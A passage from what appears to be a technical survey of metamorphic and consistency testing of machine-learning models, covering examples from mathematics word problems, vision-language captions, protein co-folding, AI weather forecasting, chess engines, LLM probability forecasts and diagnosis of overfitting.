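The case also shows a danger in checking relations against data. The clinical pilot's plan is to confirm the direction of each relation by measuring correlations in real patient records. For asthma and pneumonia, this check would reject the relation that protects patients. The tester has to base the direction on knowledge of cause and effect, and state which decision the model will support.

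### Changed numbers and recalled answers

School mathematics has fewer such ambiguities, since changing a number usually changes the answer, and the new answer is easy to compute. The edit can also show whether a model worked out its answer or remembered it. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, a model that normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. They selected problems that a model could solve at least once in ten attempts without writing any reasoning. Solving a problem this way might mean the model had seen the answer in training. They then changed one number in each problem and checked whether the model still gave the old answer.

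It did so for about 30% of the problems when it had to answer immediately, and about 20% when it could reason first. For the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters, the rates in English were 32% without reasoning and 20% with it. In Japanese they were 47% and 26%. The same version answered 99% of the paraphrased English problems correctly when it could reason first, so a tester who used only paraphrases would have found almost no errors.

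These figures overstate how much the models recalled. A check with another language model found that about 10% of the edits had left the right answer unchanged, so even a perfect model would sometimes have matched the old answer. The models also had ten attempts at each problem, which gave them several chances to match the old answer by accident. Liu and colleagues report only how often the models repeated the old answer, so an answer that changed was not necessarily correct. GSM-Symbolic instead measured how often the new answers were right, which cannot show whether a wrong answer came from recall or bad arithmetic.

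### Paired edits as a warning signal

In *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models*, Jung and Chang (2026) used both kinds of edit to decide whether to trust a model's answer. They tested five models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, small enough to run on local hardware where no larger model can check them. For each mathematics problem, one edit added a sentence saying that all quantities were exactly as given, so the answer should stay the same. The other edit changed a condition, such as by replacing "twice" with "half" or doubling a number, so the answer should change.

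Adding the redundant sentence was a good test for wrong answers because it changed 71.8% of them and only 8.9% of the right ones. Since 69.5% of the original answers were right, about 78% of the answers that changed had been wrong.

The must-change edit was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. After the edit, 11.4% of the wrong answers and 10.3% of the right ones stayed the same, so an answer that failed this test was wrong about 33% of the time, compared with 30.5% for all answers.

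There are several likely reasons. A model that guesses will usually answer the edited problem differently, which satisfies the relation. If a model gets the original problem right and then repeats its answer, the violation shows an error on the edited problem, not on the one the user asked about. Nobody checked the edited problems individually, and some of the edits were invalid. For example, doubling a number that the calculation doesn't use leaves the answer unchanged.

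Jung and Chang combined the results of both edits with other signals, such as the probability the model gave to its own words. Their system accepted answers with high scores. For the rest, it ran the model twice more and took a vote, declining to answer if there was no majority. It answered 81% of the problems, and 85.8% of those answers were right. The total number of right answers stayed almost the same, and the system used about 4.3 model runs per problem.

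### Captions with one wrong word

Some vision-language models score how well a caption fits an image. Lee (2025), in *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models*, took 40,000 photographs with human-written captions and changed one word in a caption to name a different object, colour or number. Under this directional relation, the altered caption should score lower than the original. The table gives the percentage of pairs that satisfied the relation for four of the nine models. A model that ignored the changed word could do no better than the chance level of 50%.

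| Model | Object | Colour | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 95.5 | 82.7 | 66.5 |
| EVA02-CLIP L/14 | 95.6 | 86.9 | 76.5 |
| SigLIP base | 46.6 | 47.7 | 49.3 |
| SigLIP2 base | 69.5 | 60.8 | 60.7 |

Both CLIP models were weakest at counting. For CLIP ViT-B/16, a wrong number lowered the score by an average of 0.004, while a harmless rewording moved it up or down by an average of 0.008. When Lee reworded a caption and also changed a word in it, the share of altered captions that this model scored below the original fell from 86.6% to 74.7%. Sensitivity to wording can therefore hide a difference in meaning.

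Some of the number edits may be invalid, because a photograph of three dogs also shows two dogs. The SigLIP results have a bigger problem, because a fault in the experiment, such as giving SigLIP text in a format it was not trained on, would also explain scores this close to chance. In one example, SigLIP preferred "person" to "cat" for a picture of a cat on a bicycle. Lee attributes such results to its training, which scored each image-caption pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other. But SigLIP is good at naming objects in photographs, and a model that does this well should easily reject the wrong animal.

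### Model metamers

A classifier has to discard information. To recognise a cat in any light, it must treat bright and dark pictures of cats alike. Once one stage of a network has discarded a difference, no later stage can recover it. For instance, if a stage only adds two pixel values, it turns both (3, 1) and (2, 2) into 4, so later stages receive the same value for both inputs. Excessive invariance occurs when a network discards differences that should change its output.

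Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made this visible in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They gave a network a photograph and recorded its internal activity at one stage. They then started from random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels until the image produced nearly the same activity at that stage. They call the result a model metamer. Because the later stages receive nearly the same signals, the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph, and the researchers discarded any metamers for which it did not.

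People sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers made from early stages, but their performance was close to guessing for those made from the last stages, many of which looked like noise. The result was the same for all ten image networks, including five trained on larger data sets, and for two networks that recognise spoken words.

Replacing a photograph of a cat with a metamer that looks like noise to people should change the output, but it doesn't. One objection is that most classifiers have no label for "nothing recognisable", so they must name some object. But they could still spread their probability over many labels, and these networks responded to the noise much as they did to the photograph. A stronger objection is that such images hardly ever occur unless someone makes them, so metamers show what a network ignores but not how often this causes errors on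 ordinary pictures.

Metamers that people could recognise tended to be recognisable to other networks too. Feather and colleagues conclude that much of the excessive invariance is specific to each network and unnecessary for the task. Changes to training and design made the metamers easier to recognise, but those from every network remained much harder to recognise than natural images.

### Proteins without their binding sites

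Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shape of a protein together with the position of a small molecule, called a ligand, that binds to it. When told where the pocket is, AlphaFold 3 places over 93% of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position on a standard benchmark, compared with about 60% for an older program based on physics. (An ångström is about the size of an atom.)

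Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested whether such models respond when the pocket is destroyed. A protein is a chain of amino acids, each with a side group that can attract or repel a ligand. The researchers changed every amino acid that touched the ligand in one of three ways:

- Replacing them all with glycine, which has almost no side group, removes most of the attraction.
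- Replacing them all with phenylalanine, which has a bulky one, fills the pocket.
- Replacing each with a chemically dissimilar amino acid changes both the pocket's shape and its chemistry.

They expected the ligand to leave the pocket in each case. For the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, all four models they tested kept ATP in place after the change to glycine. After the change to phenylalanine, two of the models left ATP entirely inside a pocket that should have been full, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, but three of the four models behaved the same way with a second protein complex that was not in the training data.

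The researchers repeated the three changes on 285 protein complexes with AlphaFold 3. Of its more confident predictions, 78% placed the ligand correctly in the original protein. After the pocket was destroyed, 42 to 52% still placed it in the same position, depending on the change.

The relation is more certain for some of the three changes than for others. Nobody made these altered proteins in a laboratory, and a ligand might still bind to the chain itself after the side groups are removed. The phenylalanine results are stronger evidence, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space. The models also have to place the ligand somewhere, because their output has no option for a ligand that does not bind. A low confidence score could still indicate doubt, but Masters and colleagues found that the share of ligands left in place hardly depended on the confidence.

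The models respond to some chemical changes. When the researchers added small chemical groups to a sugar so that it fitted its pocket less well, Chai-1 moved the sugar out after the first addition. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually, and Boltz-1 was the slowest to respond. A later study, *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (2026), reports a related failure in which the predicted shape of the protein itself stays the same when it should change.

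### Weather forecasts and the butterfly effect

For weather models, the relation specifies how fast the output should change. A tester makes a tiny change to the weather data the model starts from, runs the model on both the original and changed data, and measures how quickly the two forecasts diverge. In models based on physics, the smallest errors grow fastest, because they begin in small, rapid air movements and spread to larger ones. This rapid growth, the butterfly effect in its strict sense, limits how far ahead anyone can forecast.

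If errors instead grew at a constant rate λ, an initial error of size ε would take

(1/λ) ln(E/ε)

days to reach size E. Making the first measurements ten times as accurate would then always gain the same number of days, without limit. With the butterfly effect, each improvement gains less than the one before. If the first gained 3 days, the second 1.5 and the third 0.75, for example, no number of improvements could gain more than 6 days in total.

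AI weather models are among the most accurate forecasters, but Selz and Craig reported in 2023 that they lack the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues confirmed this in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026). In the physics-based models they ran, very small errors grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two, while errors in their AI models grew at a steady rate regardless of their size. They also trained AI models to run backwards, inferring past weather from present weather. These models stayed useful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days for forecasts, whereas a physical simulation run backwards quickly breaks down.

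They trace both results to the training data, which record the atmosphere at intervals of an hour or more and leave out its smallest movements. To test this explanation, they used a simple mathematical system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, at long intervals, forecast them well but had no butterfly effect. When networks of the same design were trained on all the variables at the shortest interval, their errors grew rapidly, as they do in the system itself, but their forecasts were about seven times worse.

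The pattern was similar in Pangu-Weather, a published AI model with separate networks for different time steps. The 24-hour network's forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but it had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network came close to having one, but its forecasts were useful for only 2 days. This comparison is less clear because the 1-hour network has to run 24 times for each day of the forecast, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than is physically possible, so some of its rapid error growth may be an artefact.

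*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models that forecast a range of possible outcomes. Errors spread correctly from small to large scales, but the models did not reproduce their rapid early growth. The study recommends adding stronger physical constraints, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues give a reason for caution. AI models may forecast well precisely because they learn the effects of small air movements without inheriting the errors that those movements amplify.

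Whether the missing butterfly effect is a fault therefore depends on how the model is used, as with asthma and pneumonia. It probably does little harm to a forecast for next week, because real forecasts start from fairly large errors, and large errors grow in much the same way in both kinds of model. But a weather service that used an AI model to decide whether to buy better instruments would be misled, because the model would predict the same gain from every improvement.

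## Consistency where nobody knows the right answer

In most of the tests described so far, somebody could have found the right answer, for example by running a program or looking at a photograph. But chess programs beat the best human players, so people cannot reliably judge a program's assessment of a difficult position, and nobody can yet check a forecast for 2040. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, argue that testers can still prove that a model has made mistakes on such questions by finding answers that cannot all be right.

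### The argument

Suppose a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage. No expert can say what either figure should be. But a team has to get through the group stage to win, so the second probability cannot be lower than the first. The argument has four premises:

1. Each question has a correct answer, even if nobody knows it.
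2. People can verify that the inputs are related in a certain way.
3. Whenever inputs are related in that way, their correct answers must satisfy a certain condition.
4. People can verify that the model's answers do not satisfy it.

At least one of the answers must therefore be wrong. The inequality between violation rates and error rates rests on the same reasoning. The tester needs little skill to check the premises. A beginner who would easily lose to the program can still confirm that one board is the mirror image of another.

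Violations therefore give a lower bound on the number of mistakes. If a tester finds 100 violating pairs with no inputs in common, the model has made at least 100 mistakes. If all the pairs share one source input, a single mistake on that input could explain them all. When several versions of an input should get the same answer, the bound is the number of versions outside the largest group that agrees. If a program evaluates a position as won in five orientations and lost in three, at least three of the eight evaluations are wrong, and five are wrong if the majority is mistaken.

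### Equivalent chess positions

Fluri and colleagues applied the argument to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any person. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers tested four relations:

- Rotating or reflecting the board should not change the rating if there are no pawns and neither side can castle.
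- Exchanging the two sides' positions should not change it either.
- If a player has only one legal move, making that move should not change who is winning.
- Making the move that Leela itself considers best should barely change the rating.

The table gives the share of positions for which the ratings differed by more than a given amount.

| Relation | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
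|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotations and reflections | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Exchanged sides | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

The first row uses 200,000 randomly generated positions, and the other rows use 400,000 positions from master-level games. The first row is also a worst-case rate over seven changed versions of each board, while the other rows compare one pair per position, so the first row would be higher even if Leela were equally consistent on all four relations.

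In one of the master-level positions, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate for Black fell to 0% because the move allowed White to checkmate. A person can tell which estimate was wrong here, but only because the consequences were so plain.

### Why a superhuman engine can fail badly

An engine's playing strength is an average over many games, so rare misjudgements hardly affect it. If 0.03% of positions produce a difference above 0.5, an engine that chooses 40 moves per game will meet such a position about once in 80 games. The misjudgement loses the game only if it leads to a bad move that the opponent exploits.

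Leela combines a neural network, which rates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The network alone is quite inconsistent. When Leela examined only one position before answering, playing its recommended move changed the rating by more than 0.25 in 11.2% of cases. This fell to 0.2% with 400 positions and 0.03% with 3,200. Search corrects most of the network's errors, but it covers only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. When it misses the decisive one, the final rating probably still depends on the network's initial rating.

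The researchers also tested two versions of another engine, Stockfish, adjusted so that each scored about evenly in games against Leela. The neural-network version changed its rating by more than 0.5 after a recommended move in 1.1% of positions. The version with hand-written rules, which searched about 50 times as many positions, did so in 0.2%. When limited to the same amount of search as the neural-network version, it was about as inconsistent or worse. Engines of equal strength can therefore differ in consistency, and the amount of search seems to matter more than the quality of the engine's evaluation before it searches.

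Later work on Stockfish supports this. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Méndez and colleagues found violations of every relation they tried. It also reports that Martin and colleagues reproduced the violations but found Stockfish much more consistent when it searched deeper. For each position, the differences disappeared beyond a certain depth.

Hu and colleagues had six language models from 2025 rate chess positions. These models are far from superhuman. The most accurate, Claude Sonnet 4.5, differed from Stockfish by more than three pawns on average. Turning a pawnless board by 180 degrees should not change its rating, but no model rated more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs within three pawns of each other. Part of the trouble was that the models misread the board. They gave no rating for 1,367 of the turned positions, compared with 355 of the originals, and in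 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, which was never true.

Ranking the models by the average difference between their ratings would have been misleading. GPT-5.1 had the largest average difference, about 25 pawns, but that came from 366 pairs in which it gave ordinary ratings to both boards. DeepSeek Chat's much smaller average came from only 32 such pairs. The test is also flawed because 223 pairs were only approximately equivalent, as the original position allowed castling and the turned one did not.

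### Random and guided search

At a failure rate of 0.01%, random testing takes about 10,000 positions to find one failure. Fluri and colleagues therefore also used a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random boards and measures how much Leela's rating of each changes after a half-turn. It keeps the boards with the largest changes, swaps pieces between them, makes small random alterations, and repeats this for up to 20 generations.

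With 50,000 positions for each method, random search found differences above 0.5 on 0.05% of boards, and three runs of the genetic algorithm found them on 0.2 to 0.5%. But the genetic algorithm found fewer small differences, with about 9% of its boards having a difference above 0.05, compared with 15% for random search.

The guided figures cannot be used to estimate how often Leela will fail in ordinary play, because the algorithm evolves boards to make it fail. Many of the boards it finds may also be near copies of each other. The figures do show that bad failures exist and are not hard to find, which matters if an opponent is looking for them.

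Guided search made a larger difference with a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact of the case flipped the prediction only if it was already close to 50%, but rewording the fact the model weighted most heavily flipped half of its predictions of "no violation".

### Forecasts over time and bail decisions

The forecasting experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. The table shows the share of tests with a strong violation and the threshold for counting a violation as strong.

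| Relation | Strong violation | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation add up to 1 | Total off by more than 0.2 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Four wordings get the same probability | Any two differ by more than 0.2 | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Forecasts move in one direction over time | Rank correlation with the year below 0.6 | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | Two products differ by more than 0.04 | 68.6% | 58.8% |

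For the third relation, the models forecast each of 50 quantities for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. One was the men's 100-metre world record, which can only get faster unless officials annul a result. The threshold is lenient enough that forecasts with two neighbouring years in the wrong order, which have a rank correlation of 0.9, still pass. GPT-4's forecasts for 8 of the quantities failed, so they were much more disordered than that.

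Bayes' rule requires that P(A given B) × P(B) equal P(B given A) × P(A), since each is the probability that A and B both happen. Fluri and colleagues suggest that complex relations like this one may keep exposing failures as models improve. But they took the square root of the difference before applying the 0.2 threshold, so a difference of 0.04 was enough to count as a failure. GPT-4's high failure rate may partly reflect this stricter test.

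Run-to-run variation explains only a small part of the violations. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo the identically worded question four times, 6% of the tests had a strong violation, compared with 30.8% for paraphrases. They ran this control only on the older model.

The bail experiment tested the directional relation that a worse criminal record should not lead to a more lenient decision. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 real defendants, each with five slightly worse and five slightly better versions, and asked whether to grant bail. For 78 defendants (5%), at least one altered record moved the decision in the wrong direction. Most of these changes were to or from "undecided". In only three cases, a worse record changed the decision from refusing bail to granting it, and in seven, a better record changed it from granting to refusing.

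People disagree about whether a bail decision has a single correct answer, so the first premise is weaker here than in chess. But the relation only requires that an additional crime is never a reason for leniency.

### Probabilities that guarantee a loss

Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5. The total is 1.1, so at least one forecast is wrong. Someone who treats these probabilities as fair prices will pay $0.60 for a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and pay exactly $1 whatever happens, so the buyer is certain to lose 10 cents. Philosophers and economists call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

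Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, builds on a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, that a set of probabilities allows no sure loss if and only if some probability distribution agrees with all of them. A tester who checks for sure losses therefore covers every rule of probability that applies to those events. For events with stated probabilities pᵢ, the largest sure loss is

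L = max over b of min over ω of Σ bᵢ(Eᵢ(ω) − pᵢ), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here bᵢ is the trader's stake on event i (negative when selling), and Eᵢ(ω) is 1 if event i happens in outcome ω and 0 otherwise. In the example, the trader sells half a ticket of each kind and makes 5 cents either way, so L is 0.05.

L is also a lower bound on the model's error. It is the smallest number for which the probabilities can be made consistent by changing each one by at most L. The true probabilities are consistent, so at least one stated probability must be wrong by at least L, which is 5 percentage points in the example.

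Changing the forecasts to 0.55 and 0.45 removes the sure loss and also improves accuracy. Forecasters usually measure accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The sum of the two squared errors falls from 0.41 to 0.405 if the event happens, and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

Replacing inconsistent forecasts with the nearest consistent ones always lowers their total squared error, but it can make a correct forecast wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate who is forecast to have a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The nearest consistent forecasts are 45% for both. If the true probabilities are 40% and 30%, this change improves the second forecast but worsens the first,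 which was correct.

### Does consistency predict accuracy?

If consistent forecasters are also accurate, people could use consistency to compare forecasters today on questions that won't be settled for years. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether the two go together, using ten relations, forecasters built on eight language models, and questions whose outcomes were already known. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, broke the negation relation in more than half of the tests by at least as much as a forecaster that gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its negation 0.5.

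The less consistent forecasters also had worse Brier scores. By one of the study's two measures, inconsistency over all ten relations had a correlation with Brier score of 0.85 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.66 on questions written from news articles. Error rates on a general knowledge test predicted Brier scores less well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38. Some of the link between inconsistency and Brier scores must still come from some models being better overall.

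By the study's betting measure, correlations for individual relations on the news questions ranged from 0.75 for a relation between chained conditional probabilities to −0.36 for negation. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who always says 50% would satisfy negation and several other relations. A check of their list shows that this forecaster satisfies seven of the ten and breaks the three with the highest correlations on the news questions. One of those three requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B), but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The pattern is imperfect, since one of the three did poorly on the website questions by the same measure, but it makes sense that a relation reveals little about accuracy if uninformative forecasts can satisfy it.

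*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model was given 60 days of a stock's returns and gave probabilities for 14 related events on the next day, each in a separate conversation. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167.

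The average sure loss per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and more capable models were less consistent than GPT-OSS-120B on this task. The Brier scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict daily stock returns well. The consistency and accuracy rankings still had a rank correlation of 0.91, but the accuracy ranking is uncertain because only 32 of the 105 pairs of models differed clearly in accuracy.

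For GPT-OSS-120B, 95% of the answers were identical in five repeated runs, so run-to-run variation was not the main cause of its inconsistency. Irrelevant remarks made its forecasts less consistent. Even a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning measurably increased inconsistency, and the largest increases came from expressions of optimism and from a user's uninformed guess of 70%.

Web search does not solve the problem either. Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 access to news articles and had it forecast events from ForecastBench, a regularly updated question set. Its probabilities for an event and its negation should sum to 1, but the sum was typically off by about 0.22 (root mean square). Averaging ten runs reduced violations of the sum-to-1 relations by 42%, so run-to-run variation accounted for a substantial part of the inconsistency here.

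### Consistent but wrong

Consistency does not guarantee accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow. This forecaster is consistent, because no set of bets would guarantee them a loss. The correlations come from models that were not trained to be consistent, and they may not hold once developers aim for consistency directly.

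Several experiments suggest that making a model more consistent on some relations doesn't reliably make it more consistent on others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering, strong violations of negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those of paraphrasing rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that generates related questions and adjusts its answers to make them consistent with one another. It became more consistent on the relations used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other relations nor its accuracy reliably improved.

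Yuan and colleagues compared several ways of repairing GPT-5.1's forecasts. A language model with no special training removed every violation when asked to reconcile the forecasts, but the Brier score got 4% worse. They then trained a small model on past outcomes to read all the related forecasts together with the reasoning behind each. This model reduced violations by 82 to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%. A contradiction shows that at least one forecast is wrong, but the model needs the reasoning behind each to work out which one to change.

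Training can also make a model consistent without making it informative. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) trained small language models against a simulated trader that bets on their contradictions. The models' sure losses on negation fell about a hundredfold, but in half of the first runs they ended up giving uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poorly calibrated probabilities prevented this. A model with 7 billion parameters had sure losses near zero, but it was also almost completely certain on most questions. A model that gives every answer a probability of 0 or 1 can be perfectly consistent, and Dragonevskiy treats part of the apparent consistency as a fault.

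Rewarding accuracy instead has a modest effect on consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the outcomes of past events.

The 2025 paper reports that, on long-range questions published by Paleka and colleagues, the training reduced violations overall by 15% on their betting measure, but consistency on negation got worse.

A model may also pass because it receives all the questions together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions to GPT-OSS-120B in one prompt, the sure loss fell almost to zero. The model could make its answers agree with each other, which it could not do when each question came in a separate conversation. Users normally ask one question at a time, so testing all the questions together would overstate the consistency they can expect.

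Contradictions between separate conversations are harder to interpret when a forecast can affect what it predicts. If a widely trusted model forecasts a run on a bank, customers may withdraw their money because of the forecast. Fluri and colleagues note that several different forecasts could then each come true if published. The model might give two of these in separate conversations, and the contradiction would not prove that either was a mistake, because the question has no correct answer before the model makes a forecast.

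## What violations reveal about overfitting and training data

A violation shows that an output is wrong, but the cause could be a bug, the network's design, a gap in the training data or something else. A developer who misidentifies the cause may spend months collecting data that cannot help.

### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | Violations continue whatever the training data, and stop when someone corrects the code | Correct the code, or run the same weights on other software |
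| Limit of the architecture or input format | Untrained networks break the relation too, and a different design satisfies it with the same data | Test untrained networks, and change one part of the design at a time |
| Training-data gap | Violations are most common on kinds of input that are rare in the training data | Compare rates with the density of similar training data, and retrain with the missing cases |
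| Overfitting to training examples | Accuracy falls more when the tester edits training inputs than when the tester edits held-out inputs | Make the same edits to both |
| Overfitting to a benchmark | Accuracy falls more on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty | Write new questions and edit both sets |
| Shortcut | Adding one feature moves the output towards the label it predicts, in copies trained from different seeds | Add or remove the feature, and train several copies |

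Violations often have more than one cause. For example, subsampling makes it possible for a one-pixel shift to change an image classifier's label, but the training data influence where this happens. The label rarely changes for photographs that closely resemble training images.

### Untrained networks as a control

An untrained network has random weights, so its violations cannot come from training data. Peng and Nair (2026) used untrained networks as controls in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*. They studied neural networks that approximate AC optimal power flow, which finds the cheapest way to run a power grid's generators within physical and operating limits. A grid's data file lists its generators, its lines and the points where they connect, called buses. The order of the list is arbitrary, so moving a bus to another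 row should not change the predicted output of any generator.

The researchers wrote 13 relations of this kind. Eight change labels and conventions, such as the row order or the bus from which voltage angles are measured. The other five change the bookkeeping, for example by splitting one device into two that add up to the original. The researchers tested 17 configurations, of which 2 were released models with trained weights and 15 had random weights. Every configuration broke at least six relations at a strict tolerance of one millionth of each quantity's unit, and at least four when the tolerance was a thousand times larger.

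Training data may have caused the failures of the two trained models, but not those of the 15 untrained networks. A network whose design does not guarantee a relation will usually violate it before training, even if the right data could teach the relation. An untrained network's failure therefore shows only that its design does not guarantee the relation. If a network passes before training and fails afterward, training probably introduced the violations.

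Peng and Nair also compared each released model with three untrained copies on five grids. The trained and untrained versions received the same verdict on all 13 relations. Training usually made the discrepancies larger, by a median factor of 7.5 for GridSFM-Open and 6.2 for LUMINA. This increase is weak evidence that training taught the models to depend on such details, because an untrained network can look consistent by giving nearly the same output for every input.

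Changing one part of a network gives clearer evidence about its design. Two of the untrained networks differed only in that one also received coordinates computed from the grid's connections. That network broke the relations for renumbering the buses and for adding a disconnected grid, both of which the other satisfied. Computing the coordinates involves arbitrary choices, which the order of the buses can affect.

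To find the source of the problem in GridSFM-Open, Peng and Nair renumbered the buses of one grid and then replaced intermediate values in the calculation with the matching values from the original grid. Replacing the information about which lines form loops reduced the discrepancy from about 30 to 0.00005 on the scale they used for this test. They traced the model's failures mainly to the code that prepares the data for the network, where they found an indexing bug and three poor design choices. One of these choices was to record the direction of a power flow even when the flow is almost zero, so a rounding error can reverse the recorded direction. They have not tested a repaired and retrained model, so nobody knows how many of the violations these faults explain.

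A bug can also be in the software library that runs the model. *Improving Deep Learning Framework Testing with Model-Level Metamorphic Testing* (2025) reports several faults in such libraries, including a suspected error in how PyTorch's ReLU6 function handles invalid numbers. Running the same weights on a different library or processor is an easy way to check for such faults, because the training data cannot explain a difference between the two runs.

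### Fitting the training examples

*SoK* (2023), a review of defences for machine learning models, measures overfitting as the gap between training and held-out accuracy. A tester can learn more by making the same edit to training and held-out inputs.

Suppose a classifier is right on 100% of its training photographs and 90% of held-out ones. If it has memorised the exact training photographs, editing them makes them new to the model, and its accuracy on them falls to about 90%. Its accuracy on edited held-out photographs stays at 90%, because the model had not seen the originals either. But if the training data lack pictures of the edited kind, accuracy might be 70% on both edited sets. Memorisation cannot explain the fall from 90% to 70% on the held-out photographs. The two causes are harder to separate in real networks, because a network that has memorised a picture may also recognise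 slightly edited copies of it.

Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, propose a measure of overfitting that needs no held-out data. Their method, Mutation Validation, applies a metamorphic relation to the learning program. A tester replaces some of the training labels with wrong ones, retrains the model, and checks whether the new model reproduces the wrong labels. The score is

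m = (1 − 2η)A + B − C + η,

where η is the share of labels changed and B is the original model's accuracy on the training data. A and C are the retrained model's accuracy measured against the original labels and the changed labels.

With 20% of the labels changed, a learning program that recovers every original label has A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.8, so m is 1. A program that memorises everything has A = 0.8, B = 1 and C = 1, so m is 0.68. If there are two equally common labels, a program that always predicts the same one has an m of 0.5.

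The researchers tried the method on artificial data with known patterns. In one data set, one class forms a ring around the other. A decision tree, which can only draw boundaries made of horizontal and vertical lines, scored 100% in cross-validation and on the test set, but its Mutation Validation score was 0.69, almost exactly the value for complete memorisation. Across six such tasks, 92% of the models that the method recommended were suitable, compared with 53% for cross-validation and 55% for test accuracy. However, the 92% represents only 11 of 12 recommendations, and the researchers judged suitability partly by looking at the boundaries.

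The decision tree also shows that the score cannot explain why a finished model broke a particular relation. The tree made no errors on 2,000 test points, so it had not overfitted in the usual sense. A low score means that the learning program can overfit, because it would fit wrong labels if the data contained them.

Later evidence on the method is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that it gave much steadier recommendations than cross-validation when they used each to choose a decision tree's depth ten times. *Empirical Comparison between Cross-Validation and Mutation-Validation in Model Selection* (Yu, Hamdan and colleagues, 2023) found that it was sometimes unstable in choosing such settings and sometimes chose models too simple to fit the data.

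### Fitting a benchmark

A model can also overfit to a benchmark as a whole. The benchmark's questions may have leaked into the training data, or developers may have compared so many versions of the model on the same test set that the one they chose does better on that set than on other data. Zhang and colleagues note that the second problem can arise even if no model trains on the test set.

If a model does well on a benchmark because it has seen the exact questions, editing those questions should turn many right answers wrong and few wrong answers right. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed this pattern on the school mathematics problems of GSM-Symbolic, while Qwen3-VL-2B's answers to shifted images went from right to wrong about as often as from wrong to right. Claude Haiku 4.5 could show this pattern because the original questions were in its training data, but the pattern would also appear if the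 edits made the problems harder, as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic may have done.

To tell whether a drop in accuracy comes from the edit or from an inflated original score, a tester can write new questions of the same difficulty and edit them in the same way. If accuracy falls equally on old and new questions, the edit is the problem. If it falls only on the old ones, the original score was probably too high. If the model repeats the old answer after the tester changes a number in the question, that is more direct evidence that it is recalling the answer.

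### Gaps in the training data

Some gaps in training data are easy to identify, such as traffic data without weekends or earthquake recordings in which the waves never arrive near the edge of the window. It is harder to predict whether a model can fill a gap with what it has learned from other examples. Perin and Deny (2024) tested this in *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* by creating gaps on purpose.

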